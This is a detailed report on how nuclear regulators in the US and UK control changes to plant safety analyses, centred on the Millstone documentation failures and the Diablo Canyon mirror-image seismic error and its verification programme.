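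The utility's investigation found three root causes, which Thompson (1997) reported to the commissioners in *Millstone Lessons Learned Report, Part 2*. The safety analysis report contained errors and omissions. Staff did not fully understand how the plant's licensing and design documents related to each other. The administrative process for maintaining the report would not have kept it accurate even if everyone had followed it precisely. This last finding is the most worrying, because an auditor who checked only whether staff followed the procedure would have found nothing wrong.

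The NRC then compared spent fuel pool practices at every operating power reactor with the licensing documents. It sent special teams to inspect engineering and licensing at Millstone, Haddam Neck and Maine Yankee, and required all power plant licensees to explain how they knew their plants matched their design bases.

The NRC also began a series of special design inspections. Each team combined NRC engineers with specialists from Stone & Webster or Sargent & Lundy, two firms that design power plants. The teams compared each plant's original design and present configuration with its safety analysis report. By February 1997 they had visited St. Lucie, Three Mile Island and Washington Nuclear Project-2, and the NRC had budgeted $4.5 million a year for 12 inspections annually.

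The reviews up to that point had already found many discrepancies in the safety analysis reports of a number of plants, and some plants were not complying with certain licence conditions. Millstone, Haddam Neck, Maine Yankee and several other plants had not properly maintained their design-basis information. Some licensees, and the NRC itself, had trouble retrieving the documents that made up a plant's licensing basis, which made it harder for the agency to check compliance independently. Thompson nevertheless judged that the industry's operational safety remained good and that the NRC's processes were fundamentally sound. These findings mostly concerned records and compliance, and they do not show how many of the affected plants had equipment that would have failed.

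The NRC's staff require no 50.59 evaluation if a licensee discovers that its plant already differs from the report and repairs it at the first suitable opportunity. If the licensee lets that opportunity pass, the staff treat the difference as a "de facto change" that the licensee has chosen to keep and must evaluate. Under the position Thompson set out, a plant running with a condition that needed approval could normally keep running if the necessary equipment worked and the licensee applied for approval within days. After a shutdown, the plant could not restart until the licensee had corrected the condition or received approval.

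### How the 1999 rule changed the criteria

Under the old criteria, a licensee needed approval for a change if the probability or consequences of an accident "may be increased". NRC staff took this literally and required approval even when it was uncertain whether a probability had risen. Industry guidance from 1989 was less strict and in some cases accepted doses above those in the safety analysis report. The staff warned that licensees who followed it on this point could face enforcement action.

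The commissioners resolved the disagreement by changing the rule. In 1998 they directed that the new version allow "minimal" increases (NRC staff paper, 1999). They also dropped a criterion about reductions in the "margin of safety", a phrase that licensees and staff had interpreted differently for years, and replaced it with the criteria on barriers and methods of evaluation.

The 1999 rule therefore permitted larger changes without approval but tightened control over the analyses behind them. This was a reasonable response to Millstone, where the utility had traced its problem to inaccurate documents rather than to an approval threshold that was too high. But the new criteria still relied on licensees to keep the safety analysis report accurate.

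### British licence conditions and the design authority

Under British site licences, the licensee writes the procedures and classifies each modification by its significance for safety. The licences have no equivalent list of eight criteria. Condition 14 requires arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases, Condition 20 covers changes to the design of a plant under construction, and Condition 22 covers modifications to an existing plant. A late change to the design basis of an unfinished plant would usually fall under Condition 20.

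ONR expects these procedures to carry a change through to everything it affects, including operating rules, instructions, maintenance and training. It also expects licensees to identify and archive superseded documents. If the operator in the earlier example had archived the old floor response spectrum, an engineer would have been less likely to use it by mistake, but the 1.2 g figure that someone had copied into a spreadsheet would still be there.

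Procedures like these only work if somebody knows what depends on what, and that knowledge is hard to keep. According to the IAEA, many organisations contribute to a nuclear plant's design, and the plant's life cycle of 30 to 80 years spans several generations of technical staff. ONR therefore expects every licensee to have a design authority, the part of the organisation responsible for maintaining the design's integrity and with the knowledge to do so.

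According to ONR's *Design Authority Capability* (2025), the design authority records modifications, approves the technical justification for new ones, and tracks operating experience that might affect the design. The people who operate a working plant normally remain responsible for its safety case.

A good design authority can tell an engineer why a pump has to reach full flow within a certain time and which accident analysis relies on that figure. It can still miss a dependence nobody told it about, so it needs good records as well as experienced staff.

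### What a periodic review can catch

Change-by-change screening has a built-in weakness, because each evaluation starts from the plant as the previous change left it. Take an accident with a calculated dose of 25 rem, a limit of 300 and no lower guideline. If each of n successive modifications uses its full allowance, the remaining margin is

275 × 0.9ⁿ rem

After ten modifications, the calculated dose has reached 204 rem, leaving about 96 rem of margin. The licensee would have needed approval to make that increase in one step, but none of the ten modifications required it. Real changes seldom use the whole allowance, and the guidelines stop many doses from rising this far. NRC staff could also add up the increases using the summaries the agency receives. But the dose criterion alone doesn't require anyone to compare the total increase with the original analysis.

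The combined effect of several modifications can also differ from the sum of their separate effects. One project might put a heavier motor on a floor while another removes a wall that stiffens the floor. An engineer could find each modification acceptable on its own without noticing that together they change how the floor shakes. ONR lists insufficient consideration of the cumulative impact of multiple modifications as a typical symptom of a poor safety case.

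Condition 15 of the British licence requires a periodic and systematic review of safety cases. ONR normally expects a review at least every ten years, with the first at a power reactor within ten years of fuel loading. The reviewers examine the plant's design and physical condition, the fault analysis, operating experience and the organisation. They compare the plant with current standards, check that the safety documents are still valid, and judge whether the plant can run safely until the next review.

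The review can also find problems that screening proposed modifications would miss. Engineers start screening when somebody proposes a change, but standards, scientific knowledge and the condition of old equipment can change without a proposal. A reviewer who checks the source of the pump's earthquake figure may find that geologists have since revised it, even if nobody has modified the pump.

With ten years between reviews, a calculation that goes out of date a year after one review could stay that way for nine more. ONR allows licensees to spread the work over the decade by reviewing different topics at different intervals, as long as they produce an overall assessment every ten years. It also expects them to act immediately on any major shortfall, even if the review is unfinished. The United States has no equivalent ten-yearly review. Its closest counterpart is licence renewal, which concentrates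 on ageing and time-limited analyses.

### The revisions proposed in 2026

The NRC's proposed overhaul of reactor licensing, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would alter change control in two ways. First, it would let licensees use numerical risk estimates to show that a change causes no more than a minimal increase in the frequency of accidents or the likelihood of malfunctions. The estimates would come from a probabilistic risk assessment, which models the combinations of failures that could lead to an accident and calculates how often each might occur. The usual results are the frequency of core damage and the frequency of a large, early release of radioactive material.

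In 1999 the NRC declined to allow this, because 50.59 dealt with accidents within the design basis while risk assessments also covered more severe ones. It now considers the methods mature enough. The licensee would need a risk model that fully covers the proposed change and that the NRC has accepted in an earlier application. The licensee would also have to maintain safety margins and defence in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection. The other six criteria would still apply.

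The proposal would also relax the criterion on methods of evaluation. At present, a licensee can switch to a different method without seeking new approval only if the NRC has already approved it for that purpose. It can also alter part of its existing method if the results are conservative or essentially the same. Under the proposal, the NRC could approve a licensee's programme for verifying and validating models and estimating their uncertainty. The licensee could then adopt new methods that met the programme's standards without submitting each one for review.

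Another part of the overhaul would set thresholds for when the NRC may demand design changes during construction and operation at plants that use a certified design or a manufacturing licence. It responds to a 2025 executive order that called for "stringent thresholds" once construction is under way. The NRC also proposes to make renewed licences last longer, so licence renewal would provide fewer opportunities to examine old analyses.

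The British draft principles keep formal change control and periodic review. ONR expects licensees to update a safety case after modifications, incidents and test results, and when analysis methods improve, research produces new findings, the plant ages or conditions near the site change. Under the draft, reviewers should reconsider original design assumptions, including the effect of climate change on external hazards. The draft advises particular attention to effects of a change that cross organisational or technical interfaces, and inspectors should consider a modification's incidental consequences as well as its direct ones. The draft sets no numerical threshold for reopening an analysis.

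### The dispute over lighter screening

The NRC's main argument for lighter screening is that reviewing trivial changes takes time and money without making plants safer. It said in 1999 that a strict reading of the old rule had imposed a significant burden with no clear safety benefit, and Thompson had reported concerns about only a small subset of the situations that licensees evaluated. Strict rules can also discourage improvement. A licensee with a more accurate computer model may keep using the old one to avoid applying for a licence amendment. (AI developers face a similar trade-off when they decide how much a model can change before they repeat its safety tests.)

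More paperwork can make a safety case less useful. After 14 service personnel died in the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, an independent review led by Charles Haddon-Cave criticised long, bureaucratic safety cases that nobody used. According to ONR's guide, the full Nimrod safety case could be accessed from only one computer terminal.

The main counterargument is that licensees screen their own changes, and the NRC may not hear of a decision for up to two years. Boeing made a comparable judgement when it decided that extending MCAS to low speeds did not require a new safety assessment. Licensees also have an incentive to find that a change is minor, since an amendment costs money and can delay the work.

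Numerical risk estimates would not remove this problem, because a risk model has assumptions of its own. If the model still uses the old earthquake, it can give a low risk estimate for a change that is dangerous under the revised one. If the NRC accepted the model before the earthquake was revised, it would not have caught this error. A risk model does represent the whole plant, though, so a licensee that keeps it up to date could see the combined effect of many small changes more easily than someone who reads separate evaluations.

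The proposal on methods carries the greater risk that safety cases will lose validity. It would shift the NRC's attention from individual models to how a licensee decides to trust them, and Haddon-Cave warned that safety case audits tend to look at process rather than substance. New methods also change the baseline. Suppose a new model reduces the calculated load on Support A from 70 to 55 kN. The steel is the same, but the calculated margin has grown from 30 to 45 kN, and designers can use the extra 15 kN for later modifications. If the model turns out to be wrong for that support, someone will have to find every modification that relied on it.

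## Diablo Canyon: a new earthquake requirement and the errors in the redesign

The design-basis earthquake for Diablo Canyon, a two-reactor plant on the coast of central California, changed after construction had begun. The plant's owner, the Pacific Gas and Electric Company (PG&E), had to redo much of its seismic analysis, and its engineers applied the floor response spectra for part of one reactor building in the wrong places. PG&E reported the error in September 1981, six days after the NRC had licensed it to load fuel.

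### The original earthquakes and the Hosgri fault

The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, gave PG&E permission to build Unit 1 in April 1968 and Unit 2 in December 1970. According to PG&E's *License Amendment Request 11-05* to the NRC (Becker, 2011), the seismic design then rested on two hypothetical earthquakes: a magnitude 7.25 earthquake on the Nacimiento fault, 20 miles away, and a magnitude 6.75 aftershock at the site itself, following a large earthquake on the San Andreas fault. PG&E's investigators had dug trenches, drilled cores and found no displacement in marine terraces 80,000 and 105,000 years old. PG&E and the Commission concluded that no fault near the site was likely to break the surface.

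The analysis gave a peak ground acceleration of about 0.2 g. PG&E doubled this to 0.4 g for safety-related structures and called the result the "double design earthquake".

Oil company geologists had meanwhile found a major fault zone offshore, later named the Hosgri fault. Their data were proprietary and became public only in 1971, three years after the permit for Unit 1. PG&E described the zone briefly in its 1973 safety analysis report, and the US Geological Survey then investigated it with NRC funding. The NRC required the plant to withstand a magnitude 7.5 earthquake on this fault, about three miles away, with a peak ground acceleration of 0.75 g.

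PG&E argued that the Hosgri fault did not meet the regulatory definition of a "capable" fault and so did not belong in the design basis. In NRC's *Differing Professional Opinion*, Michael Peck, a former NRC senior resident inspector at the plant, calls the outcome a compromise. PG&E wrote a separate report to show that the plant could shut down safely after a Hosgri earthquake, and the NRC let it use different methods and acceptance criteria from those in the original analysis.

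The two sides never fully agreed on the official status of the Hosgri event. In 1978 the NRC's staff wrote that they now considered it to be the plant's safe shutdown earthquake, "or at least its equivalent". This is the official American term for the more severe of the two earthquakes. PG&E did not agree, and its safety analysis report continued to give that role to the double design earthquake. The contradiction remained three decades later, when the Shoreline fault was discovered.

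### What the re-evaluation changed

PG&E reanalysed the plant for the Hosgri earthquake and strengthened it. The peak ground acceleration had nearly doubled, but not all the calculated forces increased. Peck points out that the calculated shaking at one level of the containment building is considerably stronger for the double design earthquake than for the much larger Hosgri earthquake.

This happens because the two analyses used different assumptions, including different values for damping, the ζ in the equation for a weight on a spring. If the support shakes steadily at the weight's natural frequency, the weight's peak acceleration is roughly

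a / (2ζ)

where a is the peak acceleration of the support. With invented damping values of 2% for the original analysis and 4% for the Hosgri one, and ground acceleration standing in for the motion of the support, the results are

0.40 / (2 × 0.02) = 10 g and 0.75 / (2 × 0.04) ≈ 9.4 g

No earthquake shakes so steadily, so real peaks are far lower. But the example shows how the larger earthquake can produce the smaller calculated force. A pipe bracket that passed the Hosgri analysis might therefore still fail the original one.

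The new figure was uncertain. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which advises the NRC, noted in July 1978 that nobody had strong-motion records from within 10 kilometres of an earthquake larger than magnitude 6. It recommended reviewing the seismic design again in about ten years. But in 1979 an NRC licensing board called magnitude 7.5 a very conservative value.

### How Unit 2's drawings got into Unit 1's analysis

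PG&E contracted out part of the re-evaluation. It hired URS/John A. Blume & Associates, a San Francisco engineering firm, to calculate how the buildings would move, and Westinghouse to re-evaluate much of the equipment. Information therefore had to cross three design interfaces, where one organisation hands design information to another. Robert L. Cloud Associates, a consultancy that PG&E hired after the error came to light, traced these handovers in a draft report of October 1981. Eisenhut (1981) sent the draft to the NRC's commissioners in a memorandum, *Potential Deficiency in the Seismic Analysis of Equipment and Components*.

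| Handover | Main contents | Records in 1981 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PG&E to Blume | Building drawings, equipment weights, definition of the earthquake | Sparse |
| Blume to PG&E | Floor response spectra, loads on the buildings | More formal |
| PG&E to Westinghouse and other equipment suppliers | Spectra and specifications for checking equipment | Partial |

Cloud's engineers attributed the gaps in the first row to the "close and informal relationship" between engineers at the two firms. To reconstruct what PG&E had sent, they searched central files, the personal files of PG&E engineers and Blume's project file, and relied on the recollections of the PG&E engineer responsible for the containment. Blume's 1970 report on that building listed the drawings Blume had used but not their revision numbers, so Cloud's engineers had to assume they were the versions current at the time.

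The error concerned the annulus, the ring-shaped space between the containment shell and an inner wall that supports a crane. Unit 2 is a mirror image of Unit 1. For the Hosgri work, Blume reused its 1970 model of the Unit 1 containment and added new information about the annulus. The only annulus drawings Cloud's engineers could find in the records were four sketches from PG&E and a calculation sketch at Blume, all showing Unit 2. Blume's model had therefore combined the interior and shell of Unit 1 with the annulus of Unit 2, and matched neither building.

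The draft explains that Blume worked from the Unit 2 drawings because they were easier to read, and that the firm believed the two units were identical. Robert L. Cloud Associates' *Design Verification Program* (1982), written four months later, traces the error to a sketch of Unit 2 that was labeled Unit 1 when it was sent to Blume. Both accounts can be true, since the wrong label would have confirmed Blume's belief.

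Seen from above, the annulus can be treated as a clock face. In a hypothetical example, Unit 2 has a flexible steel frame at 2 o'clock and a stiff one at 10 o'clock, and Unit 1 has the two reversed. An engineer who wants to support a pipe at 2 o'clock in Unit 1 looks up the spectrum for that position and gets the curve for the flexible frame. But the pipe is attached to the stiff frame, which shakes differently, so the bracket may be too weak or needlessly strong, depending on the pipe's natural frequency. At 12 and 6 o'clock, the engineer would still get the right curve, because the mirror image coincides with the original there.

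The curves may have been sound. Cloud's engineers thought the mix-up would not change the curves' shape, because the interior structure is symmetrical about its axis, and the 1982 programme describes the curves as apparently correct for Unit 2. A checker could find the error only by comparing Blume's model with the right drawing or with the building.

### The spectra that went to Westinghouse

Westinghouse was responsible for much of the equipment in the Hosgri re-evaluation. Cloud's draft lists, by building, the spectra PG&E had sent Westinghouse.

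| Spectra | Date sent | Status in October 1981 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intake structure | April 1977 | Current |
| Auxiliary building | April 1977, with an update for the control room slab in March 1980 | Current |
| Containment | March 1977 | Superseded in June 1977 |
| Containment, vertical motion | August 1977 | Thought valid until October 1981 |
| Turbine building | No record that PG&E sent any | Unknown |

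The March 1977 containment spectra were current for less than three months. Any Westinghouse calculation that still used them after June was out of date and no longer supported the claim that the equipment could withstand the earthquake. The list alone doesn't show whether Westinghouse made such calculations, because it records what PG&E sent, not which spectra each engineer used. Cloud's engineers had too little time to trace the inputs for some types of equipment before their preliminary report was due.

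The vertical spectra of August 1977 would have been harder to catch. A clerk comparing dates and revision numbers could have found that the March curves were out of date, but would have passed the August curves because everyone still believed them to be valid. If the August curves were wrong from the day PG&E sent them, as the mirror-image error was, they were an original error rather than a case of decay.

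Blume later reviewed its own Hosgri work, using staff who had had little or no part in it, but this review also covered only part of the design chain. URS/Blume's *Blume Internal Review* (1982) left out the effect of changed spectra on equipment and piping. The reviewers also lacked the information to check how PG&E had used Blume's results for the structures PG&E had designed.

### The suspension of the licence

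The NRC issued the Unit 1 licence on 22 September 1981, allowing PG&E to load fuel and test the reactor at up to 5% of full power. PG&E had not yet loaded any fuel when it reported the mirror-image error on 28 September, and it promised not to do so until it had resolved the problem.

The NRC then inspected PG&E's work and asked for more information. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report related to the operation of Diablo Canyon* (1983) recounts that the staff found serious weaknesses in how PG&E had carried out its quality assurance programme for design, especially with contractors on seismic work. On 19 November the Commission suspended the licence and required independent verification of seismic work contractors had done before June 1978. The staff also required further checks before they would consider operation above 5% power.

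By the autumn of 1982, the NRC had concluded that it could no longer distinguish between the effectiveness of design controls before and after June 1978, the date the auditors had used as a dividing line. Unit 1 did not receive its full-power licence until November 1984, and Unit 2 followed in August 1985.

### What caused the errors

The Commission's order also required a full assessment of the basic cause of every design error. The organisations involved looked for these causes at different levels.

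| Source of the explanation | Cause |
| --- | --- |
| PG&E, in its first report | An error in a diagram |
| Blume, as reported by Cloud | The belief that the two units were identical |
| Cloud | Informal exchanges with sparse records, and a sketch identified as the wrong unit |
| NRC staff, in 1981 | Weak quality assurance for design, especially with seismic contractors |
| NRC staff, in their later assessment | Management's failure to see what the new earthquake requirement demanded |

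PG&E's explanation accurately describes the mirror-image error but not the other problems. A mislabelled sketch of the annulus doesn't explain why the containment spectra on record at Westinghouse were superseded ones, or why nobody could find a record of any turbine building spectra. If the diagram had been the only problem, PG&E could have swapped the curves, rechecked the equipment in the annulus and loaded its fuel.

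Poor control of information explains more of the errors. Under a formal procedure, staff would have recorded the unit and revision number of each drawing and told everyone who held the March spectra that new ones had replaced them. Blume's review provides a partial defence, since many of the quality assurance standards its reviewers applied did not exist when engineers did much of the original work. This defence applies better to the 1970 model than to the 1977 handovers.

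The staff's explanation about management addresses the underlying question of why PG&E ran the re-evaluation so informally. A company that regards a new earthquake as an extra question from the regulator, rather than as a redesign of the plant, may let its engineers reuse an old model and telephone each other for missing details instead of reissuing drawings, weights and spectra under strict control. PG&E had disputed that the Hosgri fault belonged in the design basis, and its safety analysis report treated the evaluation as an answer to an NRC question. Both facts fit the staff's view, though they do not prove what PG&E's managers were thinking.

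### The Shoreline fault

The NRC accepted its advisers' recommendation and made a second look a condition of the Unit 1 licence. PG&E's Long Term Seismic Program, which produced its final report in 1988, lowered the estimated magnitude of the largest credible Hosgri earthquake from 7.5 to 7.2. The NRC accepted the work in 1991 but stated that the plant's seismic qualification would still rest on the original design basis plus the Hosgri evaluation, each with its own methods.

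In November 2008 PG&E told the NRC about a previously unknown zone of seismic activity offshore. Further study placed this zone, called the Shoreline fault, 300 metres from the plant's water intake. PG&E reported in January 2011 that the Los Osos, Shoreline and San Luis Bay faults could produce peak ground accelerations of 0.60, 0.62 and 0.70 g respectively. All three are above the 0.40 g of the double design earthquake and below the 0.75 g of the Hosgri earthquake.

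Peck filed a formal dissent in July 2013. In an email included in NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) / Privacy Act (PA) Request*, he explained that he assumed all the seismic evaluations were correct and was objecting to how the agency enforced its own licensing requirements. He argued that the safe shutdown earthquake in the safety analysis report was still the double design earthquake, and that the shaking predicted from the new faults exceeded it. The NRC had approved the more lenient Hosgri methods only for the Hosgri fault.

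If PG&E used those methods for the Shoreline fault, it would depart from the approved method of evaluation and accept more than a minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment would malfunction. Under section 50.59, either requires a licence amendment. Peck wanted the reactors shut down until PG&E had shown that the equipment would work under the stricter methods or the NRC had granted an exemption.

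In the damping example, the choice of method determines whether the fault is a serious problem. With the Hosgri damping of 4%, a ground acceleration of 0.62 g gives about 7.8 g, which is below the 9.4 g of the Hosgri earthquake. With the original damping of 2%, it gives 15.5 g, which is well above the 10 g of the double design earthquake. According to Peck, PG&E staff told the inspectors in December 2010 that the Shoreline ground motions were too high for the plant to pass using the original methods.

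Peck's chronology, published by the NRC, also describes a circular justification. In 2009 PG&E told the NRC that the new ground motions were within the levels already determined for its licensing basis, but it had compared them with the results of the Long Term Seismic Program, which he says was never part of that basis. The NRC repeated the assurance in a letter. When inspectors later pressed PG&E to assess whether its equipment would work, PG&E quoted the letter as a reason not to. A PG&E vice president told the inspectors that the NRC had agreed to using the programme to judge new seismic information, but that the agreement had mistakenly been left out of the correspondence and the safety analysis report.

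In October 2011, PG&E had tried to settle the matter by requesting an amendment. It acknowledged that the licensing basis lacked a clear process for evaluating new seismic information, and that the safety analysis report was inconsistent with NRC documents on the safe shutdown earthquake. It asked the NRC to confirm that the Hosgri earthquake was the safe shutdown earthquake, and to let PG&E compare new findings only with the ground motion from the Long Term Seismic Program.

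PG&E also wanted permission to combine the load from an earthquake, S, with the load from a loss-of-coolant accident, L, as √(S² + L²) instead of S + L. This method assumes that the two peaks are unlikely to coincide. For loads of 60 and 80 kN, it gives 100 kN rather than 140 kN. PG&E was still working out these combined loads for the main coolant piping more than 30 years after the Hosgri re-evaluation.

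In internal notes, NRC staff criticised PG&E for treating the change of safe shutdown earthquake as purely administrative and not addressing the evaluation of the affected equipment. *Diablo Canyon*, by the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, reports that documents the group obtained indicate that NRC reviewers planned to reject the request. PG&E withdrew the request in October 2012.

### The regulator's reply

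By then the NRC had completed its own analysis of the Shoreline fault and concluded that the fault's ground motions were at or below levels for which it had already found the plant safe. It told PG&E to treat the fault as a case covered by the Hosgri evaluation. An internal panel considered Peck's dissent and found no need for enforcement, and the agency rejected his appeal in September 2014. In its reply, quoted by the Santa Barbara Independent, the NRC wrote that there was "more than one appropriate evaluation method" for the new information.

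The environmental group Friends of the Earth argued that the NRC had in effect amended the licence without a public hearing. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Memorandum and Order* (2015) rejected this argument. The board held that the Hosgri earthquake had been part of the design basis since the plant began operating, so the comparison with it gave PG&E no new authority. It decided only whether Friends of the Earth had a right to request a hearing, and left the safety questions to the NRC's staff. The staff turned down the group's request for enforcement in the NRC's *Pacific Gas and Electric Company* (2017).

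The board also considered PG&E's 2013 update of its safety analysis report. Friends of the Earth claimed that the update moved the Hosgri earthquake into the design basis and removed the double design earthquake. The board replied that an update is only a report to the NRC, which does not check it for accuracy or approve its analyses. That answered the legal argument, but it raises a concern about change control, which uses this same report as its baseline even though the NRC does not check its accuracy.

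Peck's case about the licensing documents is stronger than his case about the danger. PG&E conceded that the documents were inconsistent. The board found that the Hosgri earthquake belongs to the design basis, but that alone doesn't explain why methods negotiated for one fault should apply to another. However, the plant had already been analysed and strengthened for stronger ground motion than the Shoreline fault is expected to produce, and Peck did not claim to have found equipment that would fail.

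### The position in 2026

In March 2024, three groups, including Friends of the Earth, petitioned the NRC to order the plant's immediate closure (NRC, *Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206*, 2025). The petition relied partly on a claim that a long thrust fault lies offshore. The NRC judged such a fault highly unlikely, rejected the petitioners' estimate that an earthquake would damage the core about once in 715 years, and found too little basis for enforcement.

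In April 2026 the NRC renewed both operating licences for 20 years. They now expire in November 2044 and August 2045 (Friedman, *NRC extends Diablo Canyon operating license 20 years*, 2026). California has approved operation only until 2029 for Unit 1 and 2030 for Unit 2. Opponents told the Santa Barbara Independent that the NRC had renewed the licences without resolving the seismic concerns (*Diablo Canyon Cleared to Operate Through 2045*, 2026). A coalition of nearly 50 groups wants the state to allow operation until 2045, the L.A. Times reported in August (*California planned a nuclear exit. Now it's reconsidering*, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom has left that decision to the next administration (Velie, *Newsom won't extend Diablo Canyon operations past 2030*, 2026).

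The Hosgri fault is also still under study. In February 2026 the Independent Peer Review Panel (2026), which reviews PG&E's seismic studies for California, asked the company to document the ground motion it would expect if the two sides of the fault slip past each other at 2.6 ± 0.9 millimetres a year. A faster slip rate generally means more frequent large earthquakes. The panel also asked for the supporting documents and expected PG&E to present its answers that spring.

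## Methods for finding superseded assumptions

After PG&E reported the mirror-image error at Diablo Canyon, engineers of the Independent Design Verification Program searched the finished design from 1981 to 1984 for other calculations that used the wrong earthquake data. They mapped who had passed information to whom, checked which drawings and spectra each calculation used, compared the documents with the plant, and recalculated some results from scratch. When a sample showed a general fault, they widened the search.

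Teledyne Engineering Services managed the programme. Cloud's consultancy checked the seismic work, R. F. Reedy, Inc. audited quality assurance, and Stone & Webster checked safety systems such as the emergency water supply. PG&E ran its own technical programme, later with the engineering company Bechtel, to answer the verifiers' questions and correct the problems they found.

### Mapping the design chain

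The verifiers began with what they called the design chain, the organisations that had contributed to an item's final design and the points where information passed between them. PG&E listed 61 outside contractors that had done safety-related work. In testimony that Zerbe (1983) sent to the NRC's commissioners in *Diablo Canyon License Suspension*, the verifiers explained how they had reduced this list to nine.

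The reviewers dropped 43 firms that had contributed little to the final design, for example because PG&E never used their results. They left out another nine for other reasons. Three had worked in PG&E's offices under its quality assurance programme, two had done work that the NRC reviewed separately, two belonged to the verification team, and General Electric had only advised on testing switchgear. The ninth was Westinghouse, which supplied the reactor system.

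Leaving out Westinghouse was risky because PG&E's handovers of seismic information to the company were poorly documented, so Teledyne reviewed them separately. According to one of the verifiers' files, Blume replaced the spectra for the outer containment in June 1977, and nobody could find a record of PG&E sending the new spectra to Westinghouse. The verifiers closed the file because their programme already required a check of such handovers, so its closure alone doesn't show that Westinghouse had the right spectra.

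Reedy's auditors then examined PG&E and the nine contractors. Five of the ten had no quality assurance manual or had not applied it to the Diablo Canyon work, and only three had both an acceptable manual and an acceptable programme in practice. The federal quality assurance rules date from June 1970, two years after construction of Unit 1 began. The auditors used these results to decide where to deepen the technical checks. The initial sample contained no work by Harding-Lawson Associates, which had studied the soil, but the verifiers added some after the firm's audit went poorly.

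### Checking which spectrum each calculation used

The most direct test for a superseded assumption is to compare a calculation's input with the current specification. Cloud's engineers found the points where a pipe or piece of equipment was attached to the building, looked up the current floor response spectrum for each point, and compared it with the one used in the calculation.

According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Staff Report Evaluation*, four of the ten piping analyses in the sample used inapplicable spectra, which at some frequencies were more than 15% lower than the correct Hosgri curve. Nine of 20 calculations for electrical raceway supports, which hold up the plant's cables, had the same problem. For seven locations in the plant, the engineers could find no Hosgri spectrum.

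Some of the wrong inputs were preliminary versions that had never been replaced. The calculation for the main annunciator cabinet, which houses control-room alarms, still used spectra dated 4 April 1977. In the auxiliary building, 18 of the floor spectra in PG&E's official Hosgri report differed from those Blume had issued in October 1979. An engineer who took any of those 18 from the report would have used an outdated spectrum.

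Cloud's engineers recommended that PG&E assemble the correct spectra, give every curve a unique number, control all revisions, and check every Hosgri calculation against the new set. The *Summary and Evaluation Report*, a second review of the same work, judged the check thorough enough to identify any wrong spectra, but its reviewers relied on Cloud's report and did not verify the data behind it.

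This comparison is quick and needs little judgement, but it cannot find an error in the current specification, such as the mirror-image error.

### Comparing the documents with the plant

Someone has to look at the building to find that kind of error. Cloud's engineers went on site to inspect every structure, pipe and piece of equipment in their initial seismic sample.

The first complete structure the verifiers examined was Diablo Canyon's auxiliary building, which contains the control room and much of the equipment for shutting the reactor down safely. Blume had analysed it in 1971, 1977 and 1979. According to Robert L. Cloud and Associates' *Diablo Canyon Unit 1 Independent Design Verification Program* (1982), all three analyses reportedly used the same structural properties, even though the building had physically changed. The 1979 analysis applied the new earthquake to an old description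 of the building, so checking its spectra alone would not have exposed the problem.

The main control board needed a different kind of check, using vibration tests on the installed board. The original analyst had modeled it as a beam standing upright on the floor. The tests helped engineers build a better model, in which the board behaved more like a horizontal beam resting on stiff frames and had lower natural frequencies. PG&E planned to stiffen the board with steel plates and channels.

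### Recalculating the results

Cloud's engineers checked the auxiliary building by starting from the drawings and the plant itself, because a recalculation from the original inputs would have repeated any superseded assumption in them. They calculated the building's mass and stiffness themselves, built their own model, and compared it with Blume's.

They investigated further if a property of the building or one of its natural frequencies differed by more than 15%. They compared the intermediate values because errors can cancel. For a simple structure with stiffness k and mass m, the natural frequency is

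f = (1/2π)√(k/m)

If an analyst enters both the stiffness and the mass 20% too low, the calculated frequency will still be correct. But the force on the structure is its mass times its acceleration, so the calculated force will be 20% too low. A reviewer who compared only the frequencies would miss the error.

#### Brookhaven's analysis

The NRC's staff also asked Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US government research centre, to make an independent model of the annulus where the mirror-image error had occurred. Its steelwork has 18 frames radiating from the inner wall, connected by beams that run around the ring. PG&E's model had combined the 18 frames into five and left out the connecting beams. Brookhaven's engineers modelled the steelwork in three dimensions. They lacked some drawings at first, so they built three versions with different types of joint and later used the fabricator's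 drawings to choose the closest match.

The NRC reported that Brookhaven's vertical floor spectra differed from PG&E's in both frequency and height. The older five-frame model contained incorrect masses and joints, and it could not represent some of the ways the connecting beams shook. The verifiers found no significant differences in masses or joints between Brookhaven's model and a version that Blume had revised in 1981 and 1982, but they agreed that PG&E needed to account for the connecting beams.

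Brookhaven then analysed two pipe systems in the annulus. PG&E had modelled them using dimensions from the design drawings, which didn't match the installed pipes, and had made errors at the bends. Using its own spectra, Brookhaven calculated substantially higher forces on the pipe supports than PG&E had. One system still met its stress limits. The other exceeded them at two points, but when Brookhaven used a more detailed method, it found only a slight excess at one point. The difference in the pipe stresses was therefore less alarming than the difference in the spectra.

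A later horizontal analysis showed that the annulus steelwork shook much harder than the wall it was attached to. It also twisted, so shaking in one direction caused significant movement in the other. PG&E's original analysis had considered neither effect. For two more pipe systems studied later, however, the natural frequencies Brookhaven calculated were within 7% of the existing ones, and its engineers saw no need for further analysis.

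They also found a serious error in Harding-Lawson's 1982 reanalysis of the plant's buried diesel tanks. The model divided the fuel into a grid that was too coarse to let the liquid move naturally, so the calculated stresses were too low. This was an original error rather than a superseded assumption, and Harding-Lawson introduced it while the verification programme was already under way. PG&E agreed to repeat the analysis with a finer grid.

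### Files and error classes

Verifiers opened a numbered file for each unresolved question about whether an item met its criteria. Each file recorded a concern that had not yet been proven to be a mistake. PG&E then supplied more information, and the two sides discussed it or visited the plant. The verifiers closed files that came from misunderstandings and assigned valid concerns to one of four classes according to their consequences.

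The two pipe supports from the earlier example show the differences. Each can carry 100 kN, and the figures are again invented.

| Class | Definition | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | The item exceeds its design criteria or operating limits, and the plant or its operating procedure has to change. | The load under the new earthquake is 112 kN, and a better calculation doesn't reduce it enough. The support needs more steel. |
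| B | The item exceeds its criteria or limits on paper, but a more realistic calculation or a new test resolves the problem. | The first estimate is 112 kN. A more detailed model gives 95 kN, and the support can stay as it is. |
| C | The engineering or installation is incorrect, but the item stays within its criteria and needs no physical change. | The calculation used the old earthquake. The correct load is 88 kN. |
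| D | The error does not affect safety-related equipment, and nothing needs a physical change. | The support holds a pipe with no safety function. |

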